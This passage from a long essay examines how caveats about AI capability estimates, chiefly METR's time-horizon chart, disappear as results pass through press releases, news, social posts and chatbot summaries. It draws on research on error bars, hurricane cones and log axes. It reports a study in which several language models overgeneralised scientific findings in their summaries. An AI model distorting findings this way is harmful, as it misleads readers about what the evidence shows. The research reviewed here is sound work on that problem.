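A rough calculation from these rates suggests that about three-quarters of the news stories with exaggerated advice or causal claims followed a press release with the same kind of exaggeration. Journalists also added exaggerations of their own, but less often than their reputation suggests. Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on scientists, who approve the press releases.

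The study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggerated news, because some journal articles may lead anyone who summarises them to make the same overstatement. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if busy journalists worked mainly from the press release, and other research suggests that they do.

Sumner and colleagues found no sign that more careful press releases get less coverage, though press officers might fear this. News outlets picked up 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. They picked up 69% of the releases that included a caveat about a causal claim and 51% of those without one, though the interval for that difference just included zero. Few releases had any caveats, and universities may have included them only when they were sure a story would get coverage.

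METR's launch thread on X played roughly the same role for its paper as a press release does for a journal article. If the health findings apply here, the thread's wording mattered more than anything in the paper. Announcements can also improve. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported a fall in such overstatements after the 2014 study, though a before-and-after comparison can't show that the study caused it.

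Pei and Jurgens, by contrast, found that American news stories stated findings with less certainty, on average, than abstracts did. They had people rate how certain roughly 1,550 findings sounded, trained a language model to imitate the ratings, and applied it to 6,586 findings that appeared both in an abstract and in a news story.

Sumner and colleagues coded what a text claimed, while Pei and Jurgens measured how sure it sounded. A story can use "may" throughout and still include advice that the scientists never gave. Pei and Jurgens also found that journalists tended to drop scientists' expressions of doubt, such as "we suspect", but to make numbers vaguer with words like "roughly". On their measure, changing 4 hours 49 minutes to "roughly five hours" would probably count as adding uncertainty, even if the story left out METR's interval.

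Their sentence-matching method may have made the news look more faithful to the abstracts than it was. A news sentence had to share several words with the abstract to count as a match, so the sample favours close paraphrases and misses the loosest ones. They also looked only at sentences containing words such as "find" or "conclude", which would exclude most headlines. With thousands of pairs, even a small average difference is statistically significant.

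*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) compared how news and tweets reported scientific findings in biology, medicine, psychology and computer science. Findings gained certainty at similar rates in both, but tweets generalised and sensationalised them more. Computer science findings gained certainty more often than those of the other fields but were generalised less.

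That last result is surprising, because many people generalised METR's finding by dropping the word "software". But the famous examples may not be typical. Critics noticed them because they were bad, so we can't infer from them how often caveats disappear.

### Misleading posts with sound charts

Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023), in *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, examined about 10,000 Twitter posts with charts about Covid-19 and found that many people had drawn the wrong conclusion from a well-designed chart. People who complain about misleading charts usually look for visual tricks, such as an axis that doesn't start at zero, but bad design was not the main problem in these posts and didn't lead to a disproportionate share of the reasoning errors.

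Lisnic and colleagues reported on a poster about the study that 55% of posts, apparently meaning the Covid-sceptical ones, misinterpreted screenshots of existing charts from reputable sources. They found at least one of seven reasoning errors in 95% of the sceptical posts. The errors include cherry-picking, setting an arbitrary threshold, missing a statistical subtlety, inferring a cause without good grounds and misreading the chart. The 95% covers only one side of a bitter argument, so it can't be used as an error rate for charts on social media in general.

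The result suggests that better graphics would not solve the problem. Even if METR made its error bars more prominent, someone would still read a time horizon as the length of time a model can run unattended. The misreading happens in the text that people write above the image, and METR doesn't control that text.

Other users sometimes supply the missing caveats. Lisnic, Lex and Kogan (2024), in *‘Yeah, this graph doesn't show that’*, found that misleading chart posts drew more replies pointing out fallacies and caveats than accurate posts did. However, a screenshot of the post alone omits these replies.

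None of these studies covers AI capability charts, but Sumner's method would suit them well. A researcher could collect the posts, newsletters and articles that cite each METR release, and record whether each one states the interval, the success rate, the restriction to software, and that the hours are how long the tasks take people. The coding would be quick, since it covers only four items and METR's wording is public. Getting a representative sample would be harder, because screenshots are difficult to search for and the most popular posts are not typical.

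### Summaries by language models

Many people now learn about studies from chatbot summaries, which can also drop caveats. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original abstracts and articles, which came from leading science and medical journals.

They checked whether summaries turned a result about particular people into one about a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. "AI makes programmers 19% slower" makes the first two changes, since METR's trial covered only 16 developers in early 2025.

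Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one such broad conclusion. These are the rates in the summaries, first with a simple request and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
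| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

For every model in the table except Claude, asking for accuracy made the summaries worse. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the instruction might work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. They tried only one wording, and it didn't mention caveats. A request to "keep the sample, the date and the margin of error" might do much better.

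Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science on limited evidence. They found that its results did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest Claude model they tested, produced broad conclusions in 40 of its 100 summaries, twice the rate in the originals. ChatGPT-4.5 produced them in 41, and because of that one-summary difference they counted it among the models that overgeneralised and Claude 3.7 among those that didn't. Neither result is significant by the stricter threshold that their methods section sets for these comparisons.

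The comparison with people also covers only experts writing for other experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. People who post charts on X in a hurry might overgeneralize at least as often as the models did.

Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are also small. They counted a summary as overgeneralising if it changed "bariatric surgery was associated with" fewer cancers to "is associated with", even if it specified which patients the study covered. A change of tense probably matters less for surgery than for AI, where a result can be out of date within months.

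Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, and AI companies have since released several newer generations, so these rates don't describe today's chatbots. Research on the problem has continued, and *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how language models distort certainty when they rewrite text.

Language models may also be removing caveats from papers before anyone summarises them. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after such models came into wide use. Hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%, while the rate of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed. This is consistent with authors using models that remove caution, but the field also changed in other ways over the same years.

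The drop is also small in absolute terms, at about one fewer hedging word in every twelve 200-word abstracts. Counting hedging words is a crude measure. Pei and Jurgens found only a moderate correlation (0.55) between the number of hedges in a sentence and how certain people thought it sounded. A sentence can express uncertainty without a hedging word, for example by saying that more research is needed to establish a cause.

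### Why authors leave uncertainty out

Comparing texts can show at which stage a caveat disappeared, but not why, or whether losing it changed what any reader believed. A journalist might cut a margin of error because an editor wanted a shorter sentence, because she didn't understand it, or because she judged correctly that it made no difference to her story. The obvious way to find out the reason is to ask the journalist.

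For *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, Hullman (2019) surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others and interviewed 13 influential designers and journalists. She also examined 612 charts that organisations such as The Economist, the Pew Research Center and the OECD published online in February 2019. Of these, 449 invited readers to draw conclusions beyond the data shown, but only 14 of the 449 (3%) showed any uncertainty.

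Most of the people she surveyed thought this was wrong. Three-quarters had shown uncertainty in at least one chart in the past year, but over a third did so in no more than a tenth of their charts. Nearly half had planned or tried to include it in a chart and then left it out. The reasons they gave were:

| Reason for leaving uncertainty out | Share of 85 respondents |
|---|---|
| Not wanting to confuse or overwhelm viewers | 62% |
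| No access to the information | 47% |
| Not knowing how to calculate it | 26% |
| Not wanting to make the data seem questionable | 17% |

Hullman recruited on Twitter, and people who care about uncertainty were probably more likely to answer, so authors in general may omit it more often than the survey suggests. The 17% may also be too low, since respondents may be reluctant to admit to the least flattering reason on the list.

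In the interviews, she noticed that people who wanted to show more uncertainty often couldn't explain why they didn't. She thinks this is because they see a chart as a way to deliver a message. They believe their own checks have established that the message is true, so an error bar seems to add only doubt. A journalist at a large news organisation told her, with some sarcasm, "we only show it when we want to conclude the opposite".

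The practical reasons for omitting uncertainty don't excuse people who reposted METR's chart without its error bars. METR had already calculated the intervals and put them on its website, so copying them took no statistical training. More plausibly, people wanted to avoid confusing readers. Some may also have trusted METR enough to feel that the error bars were unnecessary, even though METR's own staff say otherwise.

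Hullman also makes a logical case against leaving uncertainty out. To judge whether a difference on a chart is real, viewers compare it with how much the values might vary by chance. If the chart doesn't show that variation, viewers have to guess it, and their guesses will differ.

The jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much this can matter. Call the two horizons *h*₁ and *h*₂, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be their standard errors, measured in doublings. The size of the jump relative to the noise is

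$$z = \frac{\log_2(h_2/h_1)}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}$$

The horizons were about 5.3 and 12 hours, a jump of 1.2 doublings. A viewer who assumes each figure is accurate to within 10% gets a *z* of about 12, which is overwhelming evidence of a real improvement. METR's published intervals give a *z* of only about 1.1, which could easily be chance. The *z* of 1.1 is somewhat too low, because the two models' errors partly cancel. Still, a viewer who assumes 10% accuracy and one who uses METR's intervals would reach opposite conclusions from the same two dots about whether the newer model was clearly better.

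Hullman admits that error bars wouldn't make everyone agree, since many people misread them, but she argues that the range of possible readings is even wider without them.

The economist Charles Manski focuses more on what authors gain from sounding certain. In *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (2011), he complained that policy analysts routinely make firm predictions based on unsupported assumptions. He called this certitude "incredible", meaning that nobody should believe it, and listed six ways of producing it.

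Several of them are easy to find in arguments about AI. "Wishful extrapolation" describes Sequoia's forecast for 2037 fairly well. "Duelling certitudes" are confident, contradictory claims that opponents reach by starting from different assumptions. People can do this with OpenAI's figures by choosing either the 50% or the 80% horizon. He also listed "media overreach", but most of his list concerns what analysts do before journalists are involved.

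In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2020) examined the usual explanation for omitting uncertainty, that researchers respond to incentives. Hullman quotes one adviser's version of it: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Others defend the omission by arguing that people can't tolerate uncertainty, or that a single number helps them coordinate. Manski concluded that such arguments have some appeal in limited contexts at most, and that false certainty should not be a general practice.

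The coordination argument has some force for AI. A company planning a data centre has to choose a size, and a spreadsheet with one growth rate is easier to argue about than one with four. But the company could pick one number and keep the range beside it, so that someone notices when the plan depends on the optimistic end of the range.

If Manski is right, caveats will disappear fastest where people gain most from a confident number. The incentive is obvious for a newsletter that sells subscriptions or an investor who wants others to buy in. It is less obvious for METR, whose value to everyone else depends on being trusted. METR's chart became famous even though METR published error bars, but many of the people who made it famous left them out, so its success doesn't show that including caveats has no downside.

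## Experiments on how readers take in uncertainty

A caveat can fail because somebody cuts it before it reaches the reader, or because the reader sees it and misunderstands it. Most experiments test only for misunderstanding, because the researchers show participants the caveat. No published experiment seems to have shown people a chart of AI progress and measured how they understood it. Research on METR's chart reanalyses the data and doesn't test readers. Examples are the paper by Nguyen and Fithian and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which disputes the exponential trend. The best evidence comes from experiments with unemployment figures, health news, hurricane maps and bus timetables, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest.

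### Trust in numbers that come with a range

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people, and a fifth on the live BBC News website, on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only the best estimate, a second also saw a minimum and a maximum, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 without any caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. The difference between the range and no caveat was small enough to be due to chance.

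Researchers often report such differences as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If the answers are roughly bell-shaped, *d* also gives the chance that a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower one:

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a *P* of 50% means no difference. These are the pooled results of the four online experiments, compared with giving no caveat:

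| Outcome | Effect of a numerical range (*d*) | Effect of a sentence in words (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A randomly chosen reader who saw the range would trust the number less than one who saw no caveat in about 54% of such pairings. For the sentence in words, the figure is 65%. Adding a single word, as in "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000", didn't make readers see the number as more uncertain, so "METR estimates that" probably doesn't work as a caveat either.

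The third experiment used a range almost as wide as METR's. Participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is 12.6 times the bottom, compared with 13.2 times for METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Printing the range beside the best estimate caused no significant loss of trust. Giving the range alone, or writing it as ±99,000, reduced trust in the number by about a third of a standard deviation. Each group had only about 150 people, so the experiment could have missed a small loss, but "12 hours (range between 5 and 66)" looks like a safe way to report the result.

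The BBC test was closer to real life. On 15 October 2019, readers of an article about jobs saw the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered a survey, those shown the range thought the figure slightly more uncertain (*d* = 0.19) and trusted it no less. The respondents had chosen to take part, and about three-quarters were men. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment with 10,519 people, using Covid-19 figures, in which a range might have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

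Averages can hide readers who react badly to uncertainty. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants in a group of older American studies took a range as a sign of honesty or competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a confidence interval on a line graph confused less-educated women and lowered their trust. Three of van der Bles and colleagues' four online samples were better educated than the British population.

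Readers may also keep their trust because they don't take in how wide the range is. In the second experiment, with 877 people, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range and found no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed, although the result was close to the usual threshold for significance. Few people know whether 70,000 either way is a lot for an unemployment figure. Readers might likewise see "5 to 66 hours" as no more uncertain than "10 to 14 hours". Someone who trusts "12 hours" just as much after reading the wider range has read the caveat without understanding it. Van der Bles and colleagues say it is reasonable to trust an uncertain number less.

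The experiments included only British participants and covered only facts about the present or past. An existing model's time horizon is such a fact, but people may react differently to uncertainty about the future, such as when AI will be able to complete month-long projects.

### A randomised trial with press releases

Journalists partly determine whether a caveat reaches readers. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on 312 press releases about health research from nine British press offices. The researchers randomly chose some of the releases and suggested adding a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. Most described observational studies, and for these the statement was a caveat, such as a warning that the study couldn't show that wine had caused the extra cancers. For experiments, the statement said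 that the evidence was strong. The press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestion. Coders who didn't know which releases had received a suggestion then checked 2,257 news stories.

The trial ran into trouble because press officers had begun to write such statements unprompted, and they rejected 41% of the suggestions. The two randomised groups therefore ended up less different than planned. Adams and colleagues also compared press releases by what they finally contained:

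| Group of press releases | Releases with a statement | News stories with a statement | Releases that got coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised, suggestion made | 40% | 15% | 53% |
| Randomised, no suggestion | 17% | 10% | 56% |
| Contained a statement when issued | 100% | 20% | 66% |
| Contained none when issued | 0% | under 1% | 52% |

The bottom two rows are striking, but the press offices decided which releases went in each. Careful offices may also have more newsworthy studies, which would explain why releases with a statement got more coverage. Only the top two rows can support a causal conclusion, and they differ significantly in neither news content nor coverage.

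In the randomised groups, the suggestions raised the share of releases with a statement by 23 percentage points and the share of news stories with one by 5 points. If the suggestions worked only through the statements they added, each added statement raised the chance that a news story included one by roughly 22 percentage points (5/23). This is close to the 20% in the non-randomised comparison, so that figure may be about right, but the randomised estimate is also compatible with no effect.

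The same calculation converts the three-point drop in coverage into a loss of about 13 percentage points for each added statement, or about 24 at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval. Adams and colleagues correctly report no evidence that caveats reduce coverage, but their randomised comparison is too weak to rule out a substantial reduction.

They did get one significant randomised result. In some releases, they also suggested changing the headline and main claims to match the strength of the evidence, for example from "increases cancer risk" to "may increase cancer risk". News headlines then matched the evidence in 56% of cases, compared with 52% without the suggestion. The gain is small, but more people see the headline than any other part of a story.

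The most useful finding for METR may be that journalists added this kind of caveat on their own less than 1% of the time. Even when the press release included one, four in five stories left it out. Putting the interval in a launch post therefore probably helps, but most readers still won't see it.

### Error bars

People with scientific training don't reliably understand error bars either. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medical journals to move two averages with error bars on a website figure until the difference between them was just statistically significant at the 5% level. Belia and colleagues reported that many of the 473 respondents had severe misconceptions.

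The right answer depends on what the bars represent. Suppose two independent averages each have a standard error of *s*. They differ significantly when the gap between them is at least

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\, s \approx 2.77\,s$$

When two independent estimates have the same standard error, *s*, and the difference between them has a *p*-value of 0.05, their 95% confidence intervals overlap by 1.15*s*. Each interval extends 1.96*s* on either side of its estimate, so the overlap is more than half the length of one arm. Bars that show one standard error would instead have a gap of 0.77*s* between them. If the bars just touch, the *p*-value is about 0.006 for confidence intervals and 0.16 for standard errors, although the bars look identical. Respondents often failed to distinguish the two kinds of bar. Other readers wrongly assume that any overlap means there is no real difference.

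Belia and colleagues' respondents also overlooked whether the averages came from separate groups or from repeated measurements of the same one. This matters a great deal for METR's chart, where the models share their tasks and their errors partly cancel. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the size of the jump relative to the noise becomes

$$z = \frac{\log_2(h_2/h_1)}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2-2\rho s_1 s_2}}$$

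For the jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, *z* is about 1.1 if the errors in the two estimates are independent, as calculated earlier. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors would raise it to 1.4, and a correlation of 0.8 would raise it to 1.9, almost enough for significance. The error bars look the same in all three cases, so even someone who has kept them and knows exactly what they mean can't tell from the chart how strong the evidence is that the newer model is better.

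### Confidence intervals and individual outcomes

A confidence interval can also mislead people who want to know something it doesn't measure. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) invented a game in which two equally skilled players slide boulders across ice, and the longer slide wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Players could rent a special boulder that slides 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides vary so much (the standard deviation is 15.3 metres) that the special boulder wins only 57% of the time.

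More than 2,300 Americans recruited online each saw one of two charts of the same data. Hofman and colleagues excluded those who failed an attention check, which left 1,743. One chart had 95% confidence intervals, which show how precisely the averages are known. With 1,000 slides per boulder, these intervals were tiny and far apart. The other chart had 95% prediction intervals, which show where individual slides are likely to land, and these overlapped almost completely.

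| | With confidence intervals | With prediction intervals | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Willingness to pay, in Ice Dollars | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

The correct payment assumes that players care only about their average winnings. The difference in estimated chances was very large (*d* = 1.29). Adding both kinds of information to the caption reduced the difference to 0.40, so explanatory text weakened the picture's effect but didn't eliminate it.

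The participants were laypeople, but *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, later found in three experiments that experts also confuse the precision of an estimate with the predictability of individual outcomes.

METR's error bars show how precisely it has estimated a model's horizon, not whether the model will succeed at a particular task. If METR tested a model on 100,000 tasks, the error bars would almost vanish, but the model would still fail half the time on tasks at its horizon. A manager who saw a narrow bar around "five hours" could easily conclude that the model is dependable on five-hour jobs.

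The same confusion can make a new model look like a bigger improvement than it is. On the curve worked through earlier, Opus 4.5 has a 43% chance of success on an eight-hour task, and a new model with twice its horizon would have a 53% chance. If the two models' results were independent, only the new one would succeed on about 30% of such tasks, and only the old one on about 20%. On the remaining half, both would succeed or both would fail. Real models tend to fail the same tasks, so the example is artificial, but a company choosing a model could use such percentages more easily than a dot with an error bar.

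Hofman and colleagues asked only about individual outcomes. Someone who wants to know whether models are improving on average needs the confidence interval, and a prediction interval might hide a real but small trend.

### Hurricane cones

The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone that widens along a storm's expected path. The centre of the storm has about a two-in-three chance of staying inside it. The Miami Herald's *Folks misunderstand hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty,’ study shows. Time for a change?* explains that forecasters recalculate the cone every year from their errors over the previous five, and that it has shrunk a lot since 2003 as forecasts have improved.

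After the 2004 hurricane season in Florida, Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida*, interviewed officials and media figures and analysed 962 public comments on the hurricane forecast graphic. Many people seem to have relied too heavily on the thin line down the middle of the cone, or to have concluded that they were safe because they lived just outside it. The cone was shown on nearly every television in the state, so these people had seen the caveat but misread it. The study was exploratory, and people who comment on a government graphic may not be typical, so it can't show how common these mistakes were.

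*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) reports an experiment in which 179 students in Utah saw either a hurricane forecast cone or a set of possible storm tracks. Of those who saw the cone, 70% agreed that it showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39% of those who saw the tracks. Neither display contained any information about size. Only 39% of the cone group recognised that the forecasters were becoming less certain about the path, which is all the widening means, compared with 53% of the track group.

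Tracks caused a different mistake. In a second experiment, 43 students judged which of two oil rigs would suffer more damage. The rig nearer the centre of the forecast was always the better answer. The students chose the farther rig in 12 of 688 trials when a track ran through the nearer one, but in 304 when a track ran through the farther one. A third experiment, which let 35 students answer "equal damage", had a similar result.

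Very few of these students had been through a hurricane, so people on the Gulf Coast might do better. But both mistakes have plausible counterparts in AI charts. METR's error bars are tallest for the strongest models, and a reader could take a bar that stretches up to 66 hours as a sign that the model is powerful, much as the students took the widening cone to mean that the storm was growing. The shaded band around an extrapolated trend and the Bank of England's fan charts also widen in this way.

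*AI 2027* resembles a forecast map with a single storm track. Its authors described no other future in such detail, and readers gave it more weight than a 2027 arrival deserved. Adding scenarios would help only if readers didn't focus on the one closest to their own concerns.

### Probability words

Forecasters who want to avoid false precision often use words such as "likely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives such terms numerical ranges, so "very likely" means a probability above 90%. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues published an experiment in which 223 people read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities the authors had in mind. Their answers were too close to 50%, even when they could consult the panel's definitions. The answers also varied widely, partly in line with people's views on climate change.

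Putting the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers' answers closer to what the panel meant and made them more consistent. The benefit didn't depend on readers' politics. In 2014 Budescu's group reported the same pattern among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Many answers still fell outside the official ranges even when readers saw the numbers.

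In these experiments, putting the definition in a separate table made it nearly useless. METR's chart page similarly puts the definition of a time horizon a short scroll away from the number that people copy.

Probability words cause even more trouble when nobody has defined them. When the AI Futures Project called a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 likely, one reader could have taken that to mean 55% and another 85%. Zvi's reply that he put it at somewhat under 50% was clearer because it gave a number. Van der Bles and colleagues' results also support using numbers, since vague sentences reduced trust more than ranges did. Giving a number doesn't make a forecast better founded, but it lets readers see what the forecaster is claiming.

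### Logarithmic axes and exponential growth

METR's main chart has a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. In 2020 Alessandro Romano, Chiara Sotis and colleagues showed Americans the same Covid-19 death counts on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. About 84% of the linear group answered a basic question about the graph correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions and had different policy preferences from the linear group. An experiment in Canada the same year, by Semra Sevi and colleagues, found that the choice of axis made no difference to support for confinement measures, so misreading a graph evidently doesn't always change which policies people support.

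A linear axis has its own drawback, because people are poor at extending exponential curves. In a 1975 study, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked participants to extrapolate rapidly growing quantities from numbers or graphs. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

Suppose AI's horizon is one hour and doubles every seven months. After five years it would be about 380 hours, or more than two working months. Someone who assumed it would keep gaining an hour every seven months would expect less than ten hours. Readers who see METR's chart on a linear axis may badly underestimate where the trend leads in this way. On a logarithmic axis, they can make the opposite mistake by extending a straight line through the dots to any horizon they like, which is roughly how Sequoia arrived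 at a century of work by 2037.

Reporting growth as a doubling time may help readers judge it more accurately. In a 2020 experiment about epidemics, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people underestimated growth less when told how long cases took to double than when told the daily growth rate. METR already reports a doubling time, and people reposting its work have kept that figure more often than any of the caveats.

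The axis also changes how uncertainty looks. For Opus 4.6, the interval runs from 7 hours below the point estimate to 54 hours above it. The upper arm of the error bar would be nearly eight times as long as the lower one on a linear axis, but it is only about twice as long on a logarithmic axis. Both axes show the interval accurately, but the logarithmic one makes it harder to see how much of the uncertainty lies above the point estimate.

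Statistics calculated on the logarithmic scale need the same care. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* recounts that METR reported an *R*² of 0.98 for its trend line, which sounds almost perfect. This *R*² measures how well the line fits the logarithms of the horizons, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally at two seconds and at twelve hours, even though only the error at twelve hours would matter to an employer.

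### Dots and animations

Several researchers have tried to replace error bars with displays that people can read by counting. A quantile dotplot shows a distribution as a small number of dots, each standing for an equal share of the probability. METR's bootstrap already produces thousands of possible horizons for each model, so METR could make a dotplot by sorting them, picking 20 at evenly spaced ranks and stacking those as dots along an axis.

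For Opus 4.5 on the enlarged suite, with a point estimate of 5.3 hours and an interval from 2.8 to 12.2, a bell curve on the logarithmic scale gives approximately this:

| Horizon | Dots out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Under 4 hours | 4 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 |
| Over 8 hours | 3 |

A reader who doesn't know what a confidence interval is can still see that "more than a working day" gets three of the 20 dots. Strictly, each dot represents one in 20 of the imitation task suites, not a one-in-20 chance that the true horizon lies there, but few readers would be badly misled by ignoring the difference.

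In 2016, Matthew Kay and colleagues tested dot plots of predicted bus arrival times and found that people's probability estimates varied somewhat less than with smooth density curves. In 2018, Michael Fernandes and colleagues paid participants according to how well they decided when to leave for a bus. People who saw 50-dot plots earned on average 97% of what a perfect decision-maker would have, five percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty information. Both the data and the task suit dot plots unusually well. Bus passengers make the same choice repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, while someone who budgets for AI based on a chart may wait years to find out.

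A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one random draw. A plot comparing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 would show, in each frame, both models' horizons on one simulated task suite, and the viewer would count how often Opus 4.6 had the longer horizon. That would happen in about 86 frames out of 100 if the two models' errors were independent, and in about 97 if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. Because each frame uses the same tasks for both models, the animation reflects this correlation, which separate error bars can't show.

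Hofman and colleagues included animations in a second boulder experiment, which had 1,830 participants after exclusions. These are the average amounts people would pay for the special boulder when it won 57% of the time:

| Display | Willingness to pay, in Ice Dollars |
|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 88 |
| Confidence intervals on a wider axis | 70 |
| Prediction intervals | 52 |
| Animation | 49 |
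| Correct answer | 17.5 |

The animation was no better than ordinary prediction intervals, and even people who saw it would have paid nearly three times too much. The information in a display mattered more than whether it was animated. An earlier study had found that animations beat error bars. Hofman and colleagues suspect their result differed because an easy warm-up question stopped people from making the worst mistakes with the static charts.

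The dot in the middle of an error bar may lead readers to discount the uncertainty the bar shows. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) tested intervals, animations, density curves and quantile dotplots, each with and without the average marked. Marking the average biased people's estimates and decisions, apparently because they compared the averages and discounted the spread. However, the bias was small, and the designs that led to the most accurate estimates didn't lead to the best decisions. METR would gain little by removing the dots from its chart, and people would probably add them back.

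These experiments also don't test what happens when a chart is reposted, because every participant saw the complete display. A screenshot of an animation would keep only one random draw, which is worse than METR's point estimate because it isn't the best guess. A quantile dotplot would stay intact in a screenshot, but a journalist who wanted one number for a headline would still have to pick one from it. A range typed next to the number is cruder than either display, but anyone can copy it into a sentence.

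## What evaluators and forecasters have tried

The first post of METR's launch thread in March 2025 gave no uncertainty range. METR now puts the range next to the estimate, as it did when it announced its result for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. It has also changed its explanations, chart and tests, and other organisations have made their own changes. Hardly anyone has tested whether these changes work, so most of the evidence comes from checking which caveats later coverage kept.

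### Wording

In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa quoted the Opus 4.5 sentence and added, "we mean those error bars." Some coverage still dropped part or all of the range.

METR's November 2026 range for the speed-up at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times with a best guess of two, fared better. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) repeated the range, as did Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

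All three still led with the doubling, without its range. Infobae put it in the headline, Rodriguez used the heading "AI is now building AI twice as fast", and Zvi summed up METR's answer as "on the order of a 2x speedup". Only people who read past the top of the article saw the range. METR's wording may have had little to do with the range being included, because two of these pieces were long discussions for readers who expect detail. Still, "1.3 to 3" is much easier to repeat than a range with four numbers and two units.

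Rodriguez also avoided the term "confidence interval" and wrote that the speed-up could be "anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times as fast". This wording is easier to understand than Zvi's "CI", and more accurate, because the range was a judgement.

Joel Becker of METR described the uncertainty another way, telling Lee that if METR had added or removed a single task, its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 might have been something like eight or 20 hours instead of 14 and a half. Lee printed the remark in full. Readers can follow it without knowing statistics, and anyone who quotes it also quotes the uncertainty. But eight to 20 hours is much narrower than METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours, so readers who mistook Becker's example for the whole range would be too confident in the estimate.

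Kwa has said that he would like to add the word "human" to every mention of task time, to correct people who think a five-hour horizon means the model runs for five hours. METR's chart page now defines the horizon by "human expert completion time" in its opening sentence. The word also appeared in the headline of Faisal's (2026) article on the November 2026 update for the technology site Paktechstan, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Adding one word is easy, but it doesn't specify whether the human is new to the task or a specialist. It also can't convey the success rate, which Faisal's headline left out.

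### Explanation

METR's chart page went live in February 2026, and METR later answered eleven questions there about what the chart means. Three of the questions are phrased as misreadings, and METR begins its answer to each with "No". One of these answers explains that an 8-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Another of the eleven explains that solving a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

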